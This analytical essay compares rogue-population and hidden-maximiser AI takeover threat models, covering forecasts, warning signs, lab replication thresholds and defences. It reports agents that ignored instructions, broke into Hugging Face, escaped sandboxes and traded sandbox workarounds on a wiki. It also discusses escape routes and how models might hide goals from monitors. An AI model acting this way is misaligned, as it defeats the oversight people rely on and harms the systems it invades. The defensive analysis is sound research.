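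Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from new technologies, told Gulf News that an agent might fully escape by arranging to run on an outside cloud provider's hardware, either paying for it or hiding there. Its developer could then no longer switch it off. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, considers models that keep reappearing on new systems completely unrealistic for now, because the most capable ones need huge data centres, so few places could host them.

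Thickstun's objection is strong for models like the one behind the July attack. It is weaker for small open-weight models like the one in Palisade's four-machine chain. That model needed only one data-centre chip, but it was far less capable than OpenAI's. How long the objection holds depends on how soon a model that small can do what the July agents did.

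## Scenario exercises, surveys and forecasts

The July attack fell short of both threat models. Nobody has yet observed a rogue population that supports itself, or a system with a decisive lead over people, so estimates of how likely they are depend on judgement. Researchers have gathered these judgements by playing out scenarios, surveying one another and making forecasts.

### The Washington exercise

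*AI 2027*, a scenario that a group of forecasters published in 2025, describes AI systems that automate AI research and may then escape human control. Well-known AI thinkers and current or former government officials played through such a crisis in an exercise in Washington, D.C., based on that scenario. According to one participant, the AI went rogue so conspicuously that the players got the clearest warning they could have hoped for. They shut down AI internationally and unplugged the servers.

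The players took a few months to lock everything down, and by then a very capable system was hiding on a few computers. They had also switched off every other AI that might have competed with it. At the end of the game, most players agreed they had lost. They expected the hidden system to outmanoeuvre everyone and expand its power through hacking, social engineering or some method they hadn't thought of.

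This defeat was the players' prediction, so it reflects their assumptions. They assumed that such a capable system could run on a few computers, which John Thickstun would dispute for today's best models, and that it would recover before anyone found it. Suppose someone gives even odds to each of three steps: a copy survives the shutdown, it remains dangerous on so little hardware, and it recovers before anyone finds it. The chance of the players' outcome is then $0.5^3$, or 12.5%. The exercise gives no reason to prefer these odds to any others.

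The exercise exposed a weakness in the players' plan. A shutdown that takes months gives a rogue system time to hide, and switching off lawful AI systems removes possible defenders. But keeping those systems on is also risky, because they might have to act faster than people can supervise. Under Paul Christiano's strategy-stealing assumption, aligned systems with more resources should win such a contest, but only if people let them compete without a handicap.

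The hidden system also moves from one threat model to the other. It starts like a member of a rogue population, because it has a few machines and needs to avoid notice. The players expected it to end up like the single maximiser.

### How 75 researchers divided the probability

A survey can show whether experts outside a small group share its expectations. For *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, Clarke, Carlier and Schuett (2021) invited 135 researchers in AI safety and governance to take part in August 2020, and 75 replied. They asked respondents to assume that an existential catastrophe due to AI had occurred, then to divide the probability among five scenarios and an "other" option.

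The first scenario took its name from Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and is closest to the single maximiser. Two more came from Christiano's essay *What failure looks like*. In one, people gradually lose influence because AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure instead of what people care about. In the other, systems that seek influence set off a cascade of failures. The last two were deliberate misuse and a war made worse by AI.

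The median probability was between 10% and 12.5% for each of the five scenarios, and 20% for "other". Despite the similar medians, respondents disagreed widely. Every scenario had at least one respondent who gave it 70% or more, and 77% of respondents gave 5% or less to at least one scenario. Depending on the scenario, answers differed from the mean by 9 to 18 percentage points on average. That figure would have been about 28 points if the respondents had split evenly into six groups, each certain of a different answer.

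The median respondent gave a total of 50% to the three scenarios in which misaligned AI takes control of the future, even though the medians for the individual scenarios add up to at most 37.5%. Both figures can be right because respondents may favour different scenarios. If three people each give 60% to a different scenario and 10% to each of the other two, every scenario has a median of 10%, but each person gives the three a total of 80%. Researchers can therefore agree that an AI takeover is a serious possibility while disagreeing about how it would happen.

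Respondents weren't confident in their answers either, with a median confidence of 2 on a scale from 0 to 6. 69% said they had lowered their estimate for the *Superintelligence* scenario since they first worked in the field. Clarke and colleagues caution that respondents may have come to expect another catastrophe to happen first. If so, the drop isn't evidence that they found the single-system scenario less plausible in itself.

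None of the five scenarios describes a rogue population. Christiano's influence-seekers come closest, but they gain power because society relies on them, not by surviving on rented or hijacked machines. The survey also predates ARC Evals' published tests of autonomous replication by three years. It therefore provides no ranking of the two threat models. Clarke and colleagues also acknowledge that the scenarios could overlap. A respondent who expected many systems to compete until one won would have had trouble classifying that outcome.

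The percentages also don't measure the overall chance of a catastrophe. Someone who thinks there is a 5% chance of an AI catastrophe and gives the *Superintelligence* scenario 12% of that would put the scenario's overall chance at 0.6%. Someone who starts from 50% and gives the scenario the same share would put it at 6%.

That starting figure varies a lot with who answers. *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* describes a survey from 2012 to 2014 in which people in speculative fields, such as the philosophy of AI, put the chance of an existential catastrophe at around 20%, while technical AI researchers put it at around 7%. It adds that people who thought the subject was silly might not have replied. This problem is worse in the 2020 survey, which invited only people who already worked on AI safety or governance.

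### Sorting threat models by mechanism

DeepMind's 2022 *Threat Model Literature Review* sorts published threat models by their technical cause and by how that cause leads to catastrophe. The technical causes include goal misgeneralisation and *specification gaming*, in which a system scores well on the measure its developers chose without doing what they wanted. The review groups together several accounts in which both causes lead to misaligned power-seeking.

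Joe Carlsmith's six-step argument, Ajeya Cotra's training scenario and Paul Christiano's account of influence-seekers give similar reasons why AI systems might seek power. They differ on how many systems there would be and whether those systems would share a goal. Cotra's scenario starts with one company training one model, Alex, while Christiano's has many systems spread across society.

Richard Ngo offers one account of where the goals might come from. He expects training to reinforce some intended values, such as honesty, along with cheats, such as appearing productive, and generally useful strategies, such as gaining resources. Good oversight can train away the cheats and the resource-seeking at first, but once a model can reason about its own training, it can hide them, and training may then reinforce them. This process could produce one dangerous system or many, depending on how many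 copies people run.

Rohin Shah compares training to a search through possible programs, which favours those that score well on difficult tasks. An ideal program would list every plan, predict its consequences, and carry out the one that did best on some fixed measure. Such a program would be a maximiser, but running it exactly would take far too much computation, so a trained model could only approximate it. Shah's account leaves open whether the approximation would be as dangerous as the ideal, and Katja Grace's doubts about "pseudo-agents" apply to the same question.

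The reviewers list strengths and weaknesses for each account, judging it by how well it helps researchers choose projects rather than how likely it is to come true. They say Cotra makes a strong case under assumptions that are pessimistic but not implausible, including that companies race ahead and take only basic precautions. They fault Christiano's account for being vague about which systems would be automated and how they would fail.

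Carlsmith estimated the probability of each of his six claims, assuming the earlier ones were true, and multiplied the results to get about a 5% chance of existential catastrophe by 2070. He would add a couple of percentage points for scenarios that break his assumptions. The reviewers suggest that this method may give too low an answer, because people hesitate to put any single claim close to 100%. Six claims at 90% each give 53%, but lowering each to 80% cuts the result to 26%. Carlsmith's estimate covers takeovers by one system and by many, and he does not split the 5% between them.

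### Amodei's forecast about the internet

The most prominent forecast since the July attack concerns a swarm of agents rather than a single one. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, fears that a swarm as misaligned as the July agents, but more capable, could cause catastrophic damage. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, Amodei (2026) worries that 6 to 12 months later, between March and September 2027, such a swarm might be able to seize control of the whole internet through a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) that defenders could not easily remove. He puts the potential damage at hundreds of billions of dollars and expects the scale to grow if AI becomes more powerful without the necessary safeguards.

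Amodei bases his timing on his view that AI progress has sped up drastically since the summer because AI systems increasingly help build their successors. He also argues that the July attack was not one company's failure, since milder incidents have happened elsewhere, including at Anthropic. Franzen (2026) gives another example in *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could ‘take over the entire Internet’*. Agents identifying themselves as OpenAI systems left about 18,000 posts on a little-used German programmers' wiki, trading answers and ways around sandbox restrictions. Researchers have since found at least ten more websites that OpenAI's agents used for unauthorised communication. These findings make it less likely that the July message board was a fluke, but posting on a neglected wiki is much easier than keeping control of machines while defenders try to take them back.

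Thickstun told Gulf News that an AI takeover of the internet is unlikely any time soon, mainly because so few places could host the most capable models. He would find the fear more realistic if there were evidence that one of these models could replicate itself on other systems. Palisade's four-machine chain had already provided some evidence of self-replication, but only for a small model.

But a botnet doesn't need a copy of the model on every machine. Most of the hijacked computers could run small control programs, like those in the July attack, and take orders from a few copies of the model elsewhere. Thickstun's objection is therefore stronger against the claim that the botnet would last, because defenders who found those few copies could cut off the rest of the botnet.

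Other sceptics think that the internet is too fragmented for anyone to take over, and that defences improve along with attacks. Gulf News cites a counterexample from 2024, when a faulty update from one cybersecurity company grounded flights and disrupted hospitals and banks around the world. This shows that dependence on a few suppliers makes widespread disruption possible, but Amodei's forecast is about control, and the update gave nobody control of the machines. Small organisations such as schools, hospitals and water systems are easier targets because they can take years to repair and defend their software.

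The Siasat Daily's *The AI race is the danger, say the people who built it* points out that this is "a forecast from a man selling the product". Alarming claims about AI can also serve as advertising, but Amodei used this one to argue for slower progress, and Sam Altman of OpenAI largely agreed with him. Amodei's commercial interest is a good reason to want independent evidence, but it doesn't show that he is wrong.

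Christiano goes further in lectures he gave in November 2026. He sees a risk that an out-of-control swarm could try to overthrow a government as early as 2027, and might succeed (Christiano 2026, *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*). He thinks the July attack followed almost the same course as a takeover attempt, a view close to Cotra's "more than halfway". It differed mainly in that the agents didn't see people as obstacles to overcome and had no ambition to take full control. These differences are large, since they are much of what separates a group that cheats on a test from a maximiser that tries to seize power.

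Christiano puts the chance of an AI takeover at about 50% if developers built AI as fast and easily as they could. He hopes people will do better than that, but he thinks the risk would remain exceptionally high even with realistic policies. He expects that there could soon be billions of agents, each better than the best humans at almost everything. His forecast therefore combines the large number of agents in the population model with something close to the ability of the maximiser, and he doesn't give a separate probability for either model.

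### Why the probabilities are hard to check

Christiano's estimate of about 50% is roughly ten times Carlsmith's 5%, although the two answer somewhat different questions. A weather forecaster can check how often it rained on days with a 30% chance of rain, but there is no record of past superintelligences to show which estimate is closer. If a forecast of human extinction came true, nobody would be left to score it. Asking more experts helps less than it might seem to, because many have read the same books and made the same assumptions.

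People can check smaller forecasts if the wording is precise enough. Amodei wrote that a swarm "could be capable" of taking over the internet, so a year without a takeover wouldn't prove him wrong. A checkable version might say that by 12 September 2027, AI agents that no person directs will have kept control of at least a million computers for a month after defenders began removing the agents.

Without a clear, agreed test, some people will take any large outage as a sign that the forecast is coming true. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* reports outages in November 2026 at Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, United Airlines and the US aviation regulator. Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin said an unnamed technology contact believed that superintelligence could be responsible, although Mullin was 98% certain that the outages weren't cyberattacks. Investigations pointed to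 ordinary faults, including a router installation and a software bug, and nobody involved reported evidence of malicious AI.

Even a precise forecast may teach little if nothing happens. Suppose one expert gives the million-computer botnet a 20% chance and another gives it 2%, and an observer starts out trusting them equally. If no such botnet appears, the observer should trust the first expert slightly less:

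$$\frac{0.80}{0.80+0.98}\approx 45\%$$

If a lasting botnet does appear, the observer should favour the first expert by ten to one. Even one would be strong evidence that part of the population model is right, while a year without any would be weak evidence against the model. Neither result would be much evidence about a single maximiser, which might not exist yet or might be waiting until it could win.

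## Capability thresholds and warning signs under each model

Each threat model requires AI systems to have certain abilities first, and each should produce different warning signs as the danger builds. People can therefore learn which threat is closer before a takeover happens. Developers can test for the abilities and set *capability thresholds*, levels of ability at which they plan to take stronger precautions. Which thresholds make sense depends on the threat they are concerned about.

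### Eight capabilities compared

A capability is essential here if the scenario fails without it, helpful if it makes the scenario easier or more harmful, and unnecessary if the scenario works about as well without it.

| Capability | Rogue population | Single maximiser |
|---|---|---|
| Research ability | Helpful, for finding new security flaws and making copies cheaper to run | Essential by the end, to replace the people who supply power, chips and repairs |
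| Intrusion | Helpful, and essential if the agents can't rent machines | Helpful, though its developer may give it the access it needs |
| Earning money | Helpful, and essential if the agents can't hijack machines | Helpful, though its developer pays its costs until it acts |
| Persistence | Essential, because defenders keep removing copies | Essential once it acts openly |
| Coordination | Helpful, but growth doesn't require it | Unnecessary, unless it runs as many copies |
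| Long-term planning | Helpful, though an agent can spread by planning only as far as its next copy | Essential |
| Concealment | Helpful, for hiding machines | Essential, unless it is already dominant when people learn its aims |
| Superiority over all defenders | Unnecessary | Essential |

A population of rogue AIs can rely on either money or breaking into computer systems, so a test in which agents fail a bank's identity check is reassuring only about the money route.

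The "helpful" rating for coordination is the most debatable entry. Agents can copy themselves and evade removal without a common plan, but it is hard to see how they would replace human industry without one. If only human extinction counts as a catastrophe, coordination should probably be rated "essential".

The two models require different concealment skills. A member of a rogue population has to make a hijacked machine look normal to its owner, who may not be monitoring it. A maximiser has to hide its aims, possibly for years, from the people who train it, read its outputs and can examine its weights.

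The capability threshold for a rogue population depends on the weakest defenders, while the threshold for a maximiser depends on the strongest. Suppose 1,000 organisations own suitable machines, and an agent can break into 2% of them. A population can run on the machines of those 20 organisations and ignore the other 980. A maximiser that can overcome 980 organisations may still fail if one of the remaining 20 can stop it. AI systems will therefore probably reach the population's threshold first. That threshold is also harder to find by testing a model, because it changes with the price of computing and how quickly owners notice intruders.

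### The traces a population should leave

| Sign | Rogue population | Concealed maximiser |
|---|---|---|
| Failed attempts to copy | Many at first | Few, since it can wait until success is likely |
| Unexplained computing use | On hijacked machines and rented accounts | Perhaps inside its developer's own systems |
| Illicit income | Likely if the agents pay rent | Little need for it at first |
| Copies found in the wild | Expected | Only if it spreads backups |
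| Faster AI research | Not required | Expected if self-improvement produces its lead |
| The same goals in unrelated settings | Not required | Expected, unless it hides them |

Failed attempts should be common while agents are still bad at copying themselves. In the Palisade runs that Air and colleagues list, Claude Opus 4 failed 17 times per working copy, Opus 4.5 about five times per copy, and Opus 4.6 only about once for every four copies. The targets were easy, so a real population would fail more often, mostly at breaking in. The trend is a problem for defenders because this warning sign is clearest when the agents are least dangerous. A later fall in failed attempts could mean either that the agents are gone or that they have become competent.

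Successful copying also leaves traces. Air and colleagues list large file transfers, unusual use of AI chips, network scanning and newly started programs that serve a model. Defenders would have trouble turning these into one fixed pattern to search for, because the agents moved the weights with several different tools and each copy had its own folders, start-up scripts and settings.

Illicit income is weaker evidence, since human criminals also steal money and rent servers under false names. A copy found in the wild is much stronger evidence, but investigators have to establish what it is. Thousands of people lawfully run open-weight models, so a set of weights on a server means little by itself. Investigators would look for a harness running unattended and instructions to copy it elsewhere, and they would check that no person was giving it orders or collecting its earnings. Without that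 last check, they could mistake a criminal's tool for a rogue agent and overcount rogue agents.

### What a concealed maximiser might show

A maximiser that understands its position has reason to behave well until it can win, so observers may learn more from what AI systems can do than from how they behave. Observers can also watch the pace of AI research, because rapid self-improvement could let one system get far ahead. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that METR reviewed Anthropic's internal data in autumn 2026 and found the company developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. According to Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own, but that development could speed up further. Anthropic removed details about the causes of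 the speed-up from the public version of the analysis, so outsiders can't easily check it.

Faster research is only limited evidence that a developer could gain a decisive lead, which is one condition for a maximiser. In the earlier example, capability doubles every four months, so a three-month lead makes a project 1.7 times as capable as its nearest rival. If every developer's pace doubled, the same three-month lead would make it about 2.8 times as capable, which is still far from dominance. The ratio would keep growing only if progress kept accelerating or one developer sped up alone. Faster research is also not evidence about what the resulting systems want.

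Consistent goals are a more relevant sign, but developers also try to make models consistent. A model that is honest in every setting has consistent goals, and that isn't worrying. It would be worrying if a model repeatedly pushed towards the same outcome in unrelated tasks, without its users or developers asking for it, and resisted retraining aimed at removing the tendency. Survey results that fit a utility function don't establish this, particularly since models' errors on long tasks tend to scatter rather than favour one outcome.

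A developer can also argue that its model has no hidden goal. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) claims that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that undetected severe, pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely". Anthropic supports the second claim with its experience of earlier models, experiments in deliberately training models badly, a review of how it trained the models in question, and tests of their behaviour. It rates the conclusion from each line of evidence as only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely" to be wrong about hidden misalignment. Together they can support a stronger conclusion only if they would not all fail for the same reason. For example, skill at hiding aims could have let the current models pass the behavioural tests and also made earlier models look safer than they were.

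Anthropic acknowledges that its models may have stronger covert capabilities and recognise tests more often than it believes, and that dangerous abilities or tendencies could change suddenly as models grow. The assessment also includes a review by Claude, the company's own model. That review could catch ordinary mistakes, but it adds little evidence against a hidden maximiser, since one would presumably write a reassuring review.

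### Why some signs don't separate the threats

The value of a sign depends on how much more likely it is under one hypothesis than under another, a number called the *likelihood ratio*. For two hypotheses $A$ and $B$ and a piece of evidence $E$,

$$\frac{P(A\mid E)}{P(B\mid E)}=\frac{P(E\mid A)}{P(E\mid B)}\times\frac{P(A)}{P(B)}$$

The last fraction is how strongly an observer favoured $A$ over $B$ beforehand. Multiplying it by the likelihood ratio in front gives how strongly the observer should favour $A$ afterwards.

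Suppose an observer gives an 80% chance that neither threat is developing, 10% that a rogue population is, and 10% that a hidden maximiser is, ignoring the possibility of both at once. Some agents then break out of a sandbox. Suppose the chance of this is 10% if neither threat is developing, 80% if a population is, and 70% if a maximiser is. The likelihood ratio between population and maximiser is 80/70, or about 1.14, so the observer should favour a population only slightly.

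Suppose investigators search hijacked machines for rogue copies. They have a 1% chance of finding some if neither threat is developing, 60% if a population is developing, and 10% if a maximiser is. All these figures are invented. Each of the last three rows shows what the observer should believe after learning only the fact in that row.

| What the observer learns | Neither | Rogue population | Hidden maximiser |
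|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 80% | 10% | 10% |
| Agents have broken out of a sandbox | 35% | 35% | 30% |
| Investigators have found rogue copies | 10% | 77% | 13% |
| Investigators have searched and found none | 86% | 4% | 10% |

The break-out raises the combined chance of the two threats from 20% to 65%, which may be enough to justify stopping a test. But it barely helps the observer choose between defences against a population and defences against a maximiser. The same is largely true of the attack on Hugging Face, since either threat could begin with agents that ignore their instructions and take access they were never given.

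Ten independent break-outs would favour the population threat model over the single-maximiser one by nearly four to one, since $(80/70)^{10}\approx 3.8$. But if all ten come from one careless set-up or one model's training, they provide little more evidence than a single break-out would.

An unsuccessful search cuts the chance that a rogue population exists by more than half but leaves the chance of a maximiser almost unchanged. People could therefore search honestly and carefully, become much more confident that no rogue population exists, and still learn almost nothing about whether a maximiser does.

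### Whether small outbreaks would help

80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI* describes the July attack as a warning shot, an early failure that does limited harm and alerts people to a larger danger. The attack prompted a response. By early September, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies had asked the US government to build tools for pacing automated AI development, and Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had announced a bill to ban superintelligence. More than 100 companies had also signed a non-binding pledge on defence against AI-driven cyberattacks.

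The attack also made people look for earlier incidents. 80,000 Hours lists OpenAI agents' use of a German programming wiki in May and June, which came to light on 4 September. It also lists an attack on the software service RubyGems two months before the July attack. OpenAI confirmed the RubyGems attack on 11 September and described what the agents did there as benign. Warning signs had been available for months, but hardly anyone recognised them until after a larger incident, when people knew what to look for.

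How often such signs appear depends heavily on the test. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs and found three intrusions into real companies, about one in 47,000 runs. The UK's AI Security Institute found unsanctioned actions against real targets in 10 of 122 runs of its own test, about one in 12. A developer that saw only the first figure might think these failures were extremely rare.

Outbreaks could also create false confidence, because defenders mostly see the ones they can defeat. If there were 100 outbreaks, defenders might remove 60 within a week and 30 after several months, and never notice the last ten. Their records would then list 90 outbreaks, all defeated. An agent able to hide as well as a maximiser would be among the ten they missed. If many rogue agents were active, a maximiser's backup copies might also be mistaken for another ordinary outbreak.

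The response to an outbreak can also make concealment more likely. If developers penalise all the bad behaviour their monitors catch, a model may learn either to behave better or to avoid the monitors, and the records will look similar in both cases. Richard Ngo describes this problem in his account of training, where oversight works until a model can reason about the oversight.

Whether an outbreak serves as a warning of a maximiser therefore depends on what people learn from it. Fixing the flaw that let agents out helps against agents of similar ability. Finding out why training produced agents that ignored their instructions could help against much more capable systems, since those would come from similar training. According to 80,000 Hours, the July agents ignored theirs partly because OpenAI had trained them to keep trying, so those stuck on impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat.

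### Replication in Anthropic's policy

Companies could require stronger precautions before a model that can replicate goes into use, and Anthropic once planned to. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, is a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the first version matched levels of capability to required protections, called AI Safety Levels or ASLs, and committed Anthropic to pausing if it couldn't put them in place in time. According to Air and colleagues, autonomous replication was one of the triggers for ASL-3 protections.

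In version 2.0, from October 2024, Anthropic turned the trigger into a "checkpoint". A model that reached it would undergo further evaluation, and the company would speed up work on stronger safeguards, but those safeguards would no longer follow automatically. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains that the company had used replication partly to have some threshold in place while it worked out the threats. It now believed that these abilities, at the levels it had first considered, did not require ASL-3 protections.

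*Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy* criticises the company for downgrading the threshold without explaining why. This is slightly unfair, because the changelog does give an explanation, but it is mostly a conclusion. Anthropic doesn't describe what a model at the old threshold could do, or why weaker protections would be enough. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* complains more specifically that the old policy aimed at containment, which covers both models that copy themselves out and thieves who steal weights, while version 2.0 covered only security.

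Version 3.0, from February 2026, removed replication from the ASL-3 thresholds. In the changelog, Anthropic calls this version a comprehensive rewrite and gives no separate reason for removing replication. The main reason it gives for the rewrite is that if one developer paused alone, the least careful companies might set the pace. This explains why Anthropic now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, but it doesn't specifically explain why replication was removed.

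Version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026, has four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons. The third concerns misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, whose sabotage could make a later catastrophe much more likely. Anthropic expects this danger to arise first inside AI companies, where a system could manipulate how developers train its successors. The fourth concerns AI systems that automate or dramatically speed up research.

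The last two thresholds fit the maximiser much better than the population. They cover concealment and self-improvement, and neither requires a model to survive outside the company. Anthropic has in effect moved from a threshold based on escape to thresholds based on what a trusted system could do from inside the company. That is a reasonable priority for a company whose own models do much of its research, but it means that no test for replication triggers any action.

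### The research threshold and the events of November

Anthropic considers the research threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. It also considers the threshold met if it observes or expects AI progress at double the previous rate, plausibly because of automation, with further acceleration likely. Doubling the rate is a demanding standard. If computing power and efficiency each triple in a normal year, effective scale grows by a factor of $3\times3=9$. At double the rate, it grows as much in one year as it normally would in two, a factor of $9^2=81$.

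METR found that Anthropic was moving about twice as fast as a year earlier. That doesn't automatically meet this test, because the policy compares progress with a baseline from before AI contributed much to research. On 9 November 2026, Anthropic judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain. The next day, it stated in a filing that it had met the threshold, based on expected future models and the overall rate of progress (quoted in Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*).

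A threshold based on expectations can give earlier warning than one that applies only to a finished model, but it relies more on judgement. In February, Anthropic (2026) wrote that ruling out its previous research threshold with confidence was already becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company paused the general release of new advanced models on 30 November so that safety and security could keep up with development.

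### OpenAI's categories and what a replication threshold could add

OpenAI made a similar change in the second version of its Preparedness Framework, published in 2025. Air and colleagues report that the company moved autonomous replication from a tracked category to a research category, so a model's ability to replicate no longer holds up its release. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company began rewriting the framework again after the Hugging Face attack.

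OpenAI still has a threshold for hacking, which covers part of what a replicating agent needs. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced on 1 September that its Astra model had reached the Critical level, meaning that with the right tools and access it can find unknown flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. A model at that level could presumably break into the weakly protected machines a population would run on. But a population doesn't need such a capable model, since the agents in Palisade's four-machine chain ran on a small model that only had to break into easy targets.

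Other test developers still test for replication. Liu and colleagues at the Shanghai AI Laboratory assess it as one of five main risks, alongside hacking, manipulation, strategic deception and uncontrolled AI research. An earlier version of their framework also covered collusion between agents, the capability that would do most to make a scattered population more dangerous.

The companies' decisions are defensible, since copying a model does little harm by itself and the first replication tests used levels of ability that turned out not to be very dangerous. Still, Anthropic dropped the threshold in the month it released Claude Opus 4.6, which did best in the Palisade study at installing working copies of another company's model. That suggests replication stopped being a trigger at about the time the skill became common.

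A restored threshold would help most against a closed model that copies itself off its developer's servers. It would help much less with open-weight models, because a population could run on one that a company in any country had already released. It would also apply to models one at a time, while the harm from a population depends on how many agents are running and how quickly defenders remove them.

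## Interventions against each threat

Most defences against a rogue population slow its growth. A population that funds itself grows only if its agents can afford new copies faster than defenders remove old ones. Defenders can therefore cut the agents' income, make copying more expensive or find agents sooner, without having to outwit the population as a whole. Once a maximiser has a decisive lead, people have no comparable way to hold it back, so nearly all the useful defences against it have to work before then.

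### Raising the cost of each copy

Developers can block one way for models to escape human control by protecting the models' weights. In the *RepliBench* tests, models could take weights that had only simple security, so basic precautions aren't enough. Limiting how fast data can leave the network that holds the weights also helps, because the files are large. At one gigabyte an hour, a terabyte takes about six weeks to copy out, which gives staff time to notice. Anthropic recently found and fixed more than 18,000 internal security problems, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, a sign of how many weaknesses there can be even at a company that takes the threat seriously. Protecting weights doesn't stop agents that copy only their text files, or agents that run on open-weight models.

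Customer checks by cloud providers interrupt the next step, obtaining computing power. The models in *RepliBench* struggled with identity checks, which is some evidence that the checks work, though those models date from 2025 and scores have been rising. The checks don't prevent the use of hijacked machines, and they are less useful if some providers don't use them.

Agent identification would extend the same idea to banks, websites and employers. Each lawful agent would carry a digital credential naming the person or company responsible for it, and services could refuse agents without one. This would make it harder for rogue agents to rent machines and earn money, and would help investigators work out who was responsible for an agent they had found. There is very little evidence about how well it would work at scale. Cryptographic signatures are easy to use, and the July agents used them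 among themselves. But those agents also got into Hugging Face with other people's login details, and a rogue agent could use a stolen credential to get past identification checks in the same way.

Payment controls, such as frozen accounts, interrupt the earning of upkeep. AISI found models relatively good at obtaining money in simplified tests, so this step may not hold agents back for long without such controls. They don't have to stop every payment, because a paying agent's surplus is small. In the earlier example, an agent earned $40 a day, spent $28 and needed $240 to set up a copy, so the population added 5% a day while defenders removed 3%. If customer checks raise the cost of a copy to $300, the population adds 4% and still grows. If payment controls instead take a tenth of each agent's income, it adds 3.3% and still grows. With both measures together, it adds

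$$\frac{36-28}{300}\approx 2.7\%$$

a day, which is less than defenders remove, so it shrinks. A trial of either measure alone would have looked like a failure.

Agents on hijacked machines pay no rent, so the equivalent measure against them is patching, which means fixing the flaws that let intruders in. In the earlier example, where each agent left three successors, patching two-thirds of the suitable machines would stop growth. Faster detection lowers that share. If owners notice an intruder after 30 hours instead of 50, each agent leaves 1.8 successors, and patching about 44% of the machines is enough. Patching is less reliable against agents that can adapt than against conventional worms, and some organisations are slow to do it.

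### What a takedown achieves

Takedowns act on the fifth step, surviving removal. In October 2020, Microsoft and several partners moved against TrickBot, a botnet that had infected more than a million devices since 2016. Its operators controlled these devices through far fewer servers. Microsoft identified 69 servers and disabled 62. The operators tried to add 59 more, and Microsoft disabled all but one. Within a week of announcing the operation, the company had disabled 120 of the 128 servers it had found (94%).

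TrickBot survived anyway. In November 2021, criminals used computers infected with it to bring back Emotet, the botnet that police had disrupted that January.

A similar result against AI agents would set them back a few months. Cutting a population from 128 to 8 undoes four doublings, so the paying population, which doubled every 35 days, would recover in 140 days. Even after losing 99% of its agents, it would recover in less than eight months. A takedown has a lasting effect only if defenders use that time to change the conditions for growth, for example by patching the flaw the agents relied on.

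TrickBot's infected devices waited for orders, so disabling a few servers could cut off many of them. AI agents that each hold their own weights would not depend on central servers, and defenders would have to find them one by one. Agents that use a company's model would be easier to stop, since the company can refuse to serve them. People had to rebuild TrickBot, and police can arrest people, whereas agents could rebuild their own network. However, a large model needs specialised chips, so defenders would have far fewer machines to search than the million or so that TrickBot infected.

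Governments would also need help from other countries, and getting it depends on establishing who is responsible. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants played senior US officials advising the president during a global cyberattack. A week into the game, they learned that the attackers were uncontrolled AI agents with no known motive. Attribution emerged as key to shaping the international response. A government that suspects a rival state of the attack is unlikely to ask that state to help with the clean-up.

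Defensive AI could speed up both patching and removal. The best recent evidence comes from OpenAI, which set teams of agents to attack its own research systems in September 2026. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents found unknown flaws that let them escape sandboxes and reach the internet, and the company fixed them. This shows that agents can find weaknesses in a system when its owner gives them access, but not that they could find hostile agents hidden on other people's machines. Defensive agents also might not stay loyal, since most of the July agents that recognised the attack on Hugging Face as improper joined it anyway. Defenders would be safer using models unrelated to the ones they are hunting.

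### The problem of open-weight models

Releasing a model's weights makes the first step of the population threat very easy, and the developer can't recall them afterwards. A ban on new releases would leave existing copies in circulation and would apply only in the countries that adopted it.

Willison notes that Anthropic has said it never advocated such a ban. It wants a crackdown on industrial-scale *distillation*, in which one developer trains a model on the outputs of another's. Since some open-weight developers distil closed models, a crackdown might delay stronger open-weight models, but it wouldn't affect models that people have already downloaded.

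Casper and colleagues estimate that open-weight models lag closed ones by 3 to 12 months. Testing the best closed models therefore gives defenders some warning of what anyone will soon be able to download. Defenders can also use the closed models in the meantime. If capability doubles every four months, those models are 1.7 to 8 times as capable as the open-weight ones. But this protects a hospital only if someone uses a closed model to secure the hospital's systems.

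Agents that run on open-weight models still need machines and electricity, and they need money if they rent the machines. Customer checks, payment controls, patching and takedowns therefore work about as well against them as against agents that run on a stolen model, and the controls that fail are mainly those on the models themselves.

### Alignment before deployment

A developer that gives a system the right goals prevents the maximiser threat at its first stage, so prevention doesn't depend on any later stage. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei argues that the right choices can make AI's risks very small. According to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*, developers would use the time gained from slower progress for alignment research, better security and testing, and *interpretability*, the study of what happens inside a model.

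Interpretability matters most when a model conceals its goal, because in principle it could expose that goal even if the model's behaviour doesn't. Current methods are still limited. Behavioural tests are more mature, but a maximiser that hides its goal would pass them.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complains that Amodei asserts, more than he argues, that careful work will be enough (thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). Mowshowitz accepts that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but he and Amodei disagree about whether the same approach will work for systems much more capable than the people checking them. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, doubts that researchers are only a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align a superintelligence.

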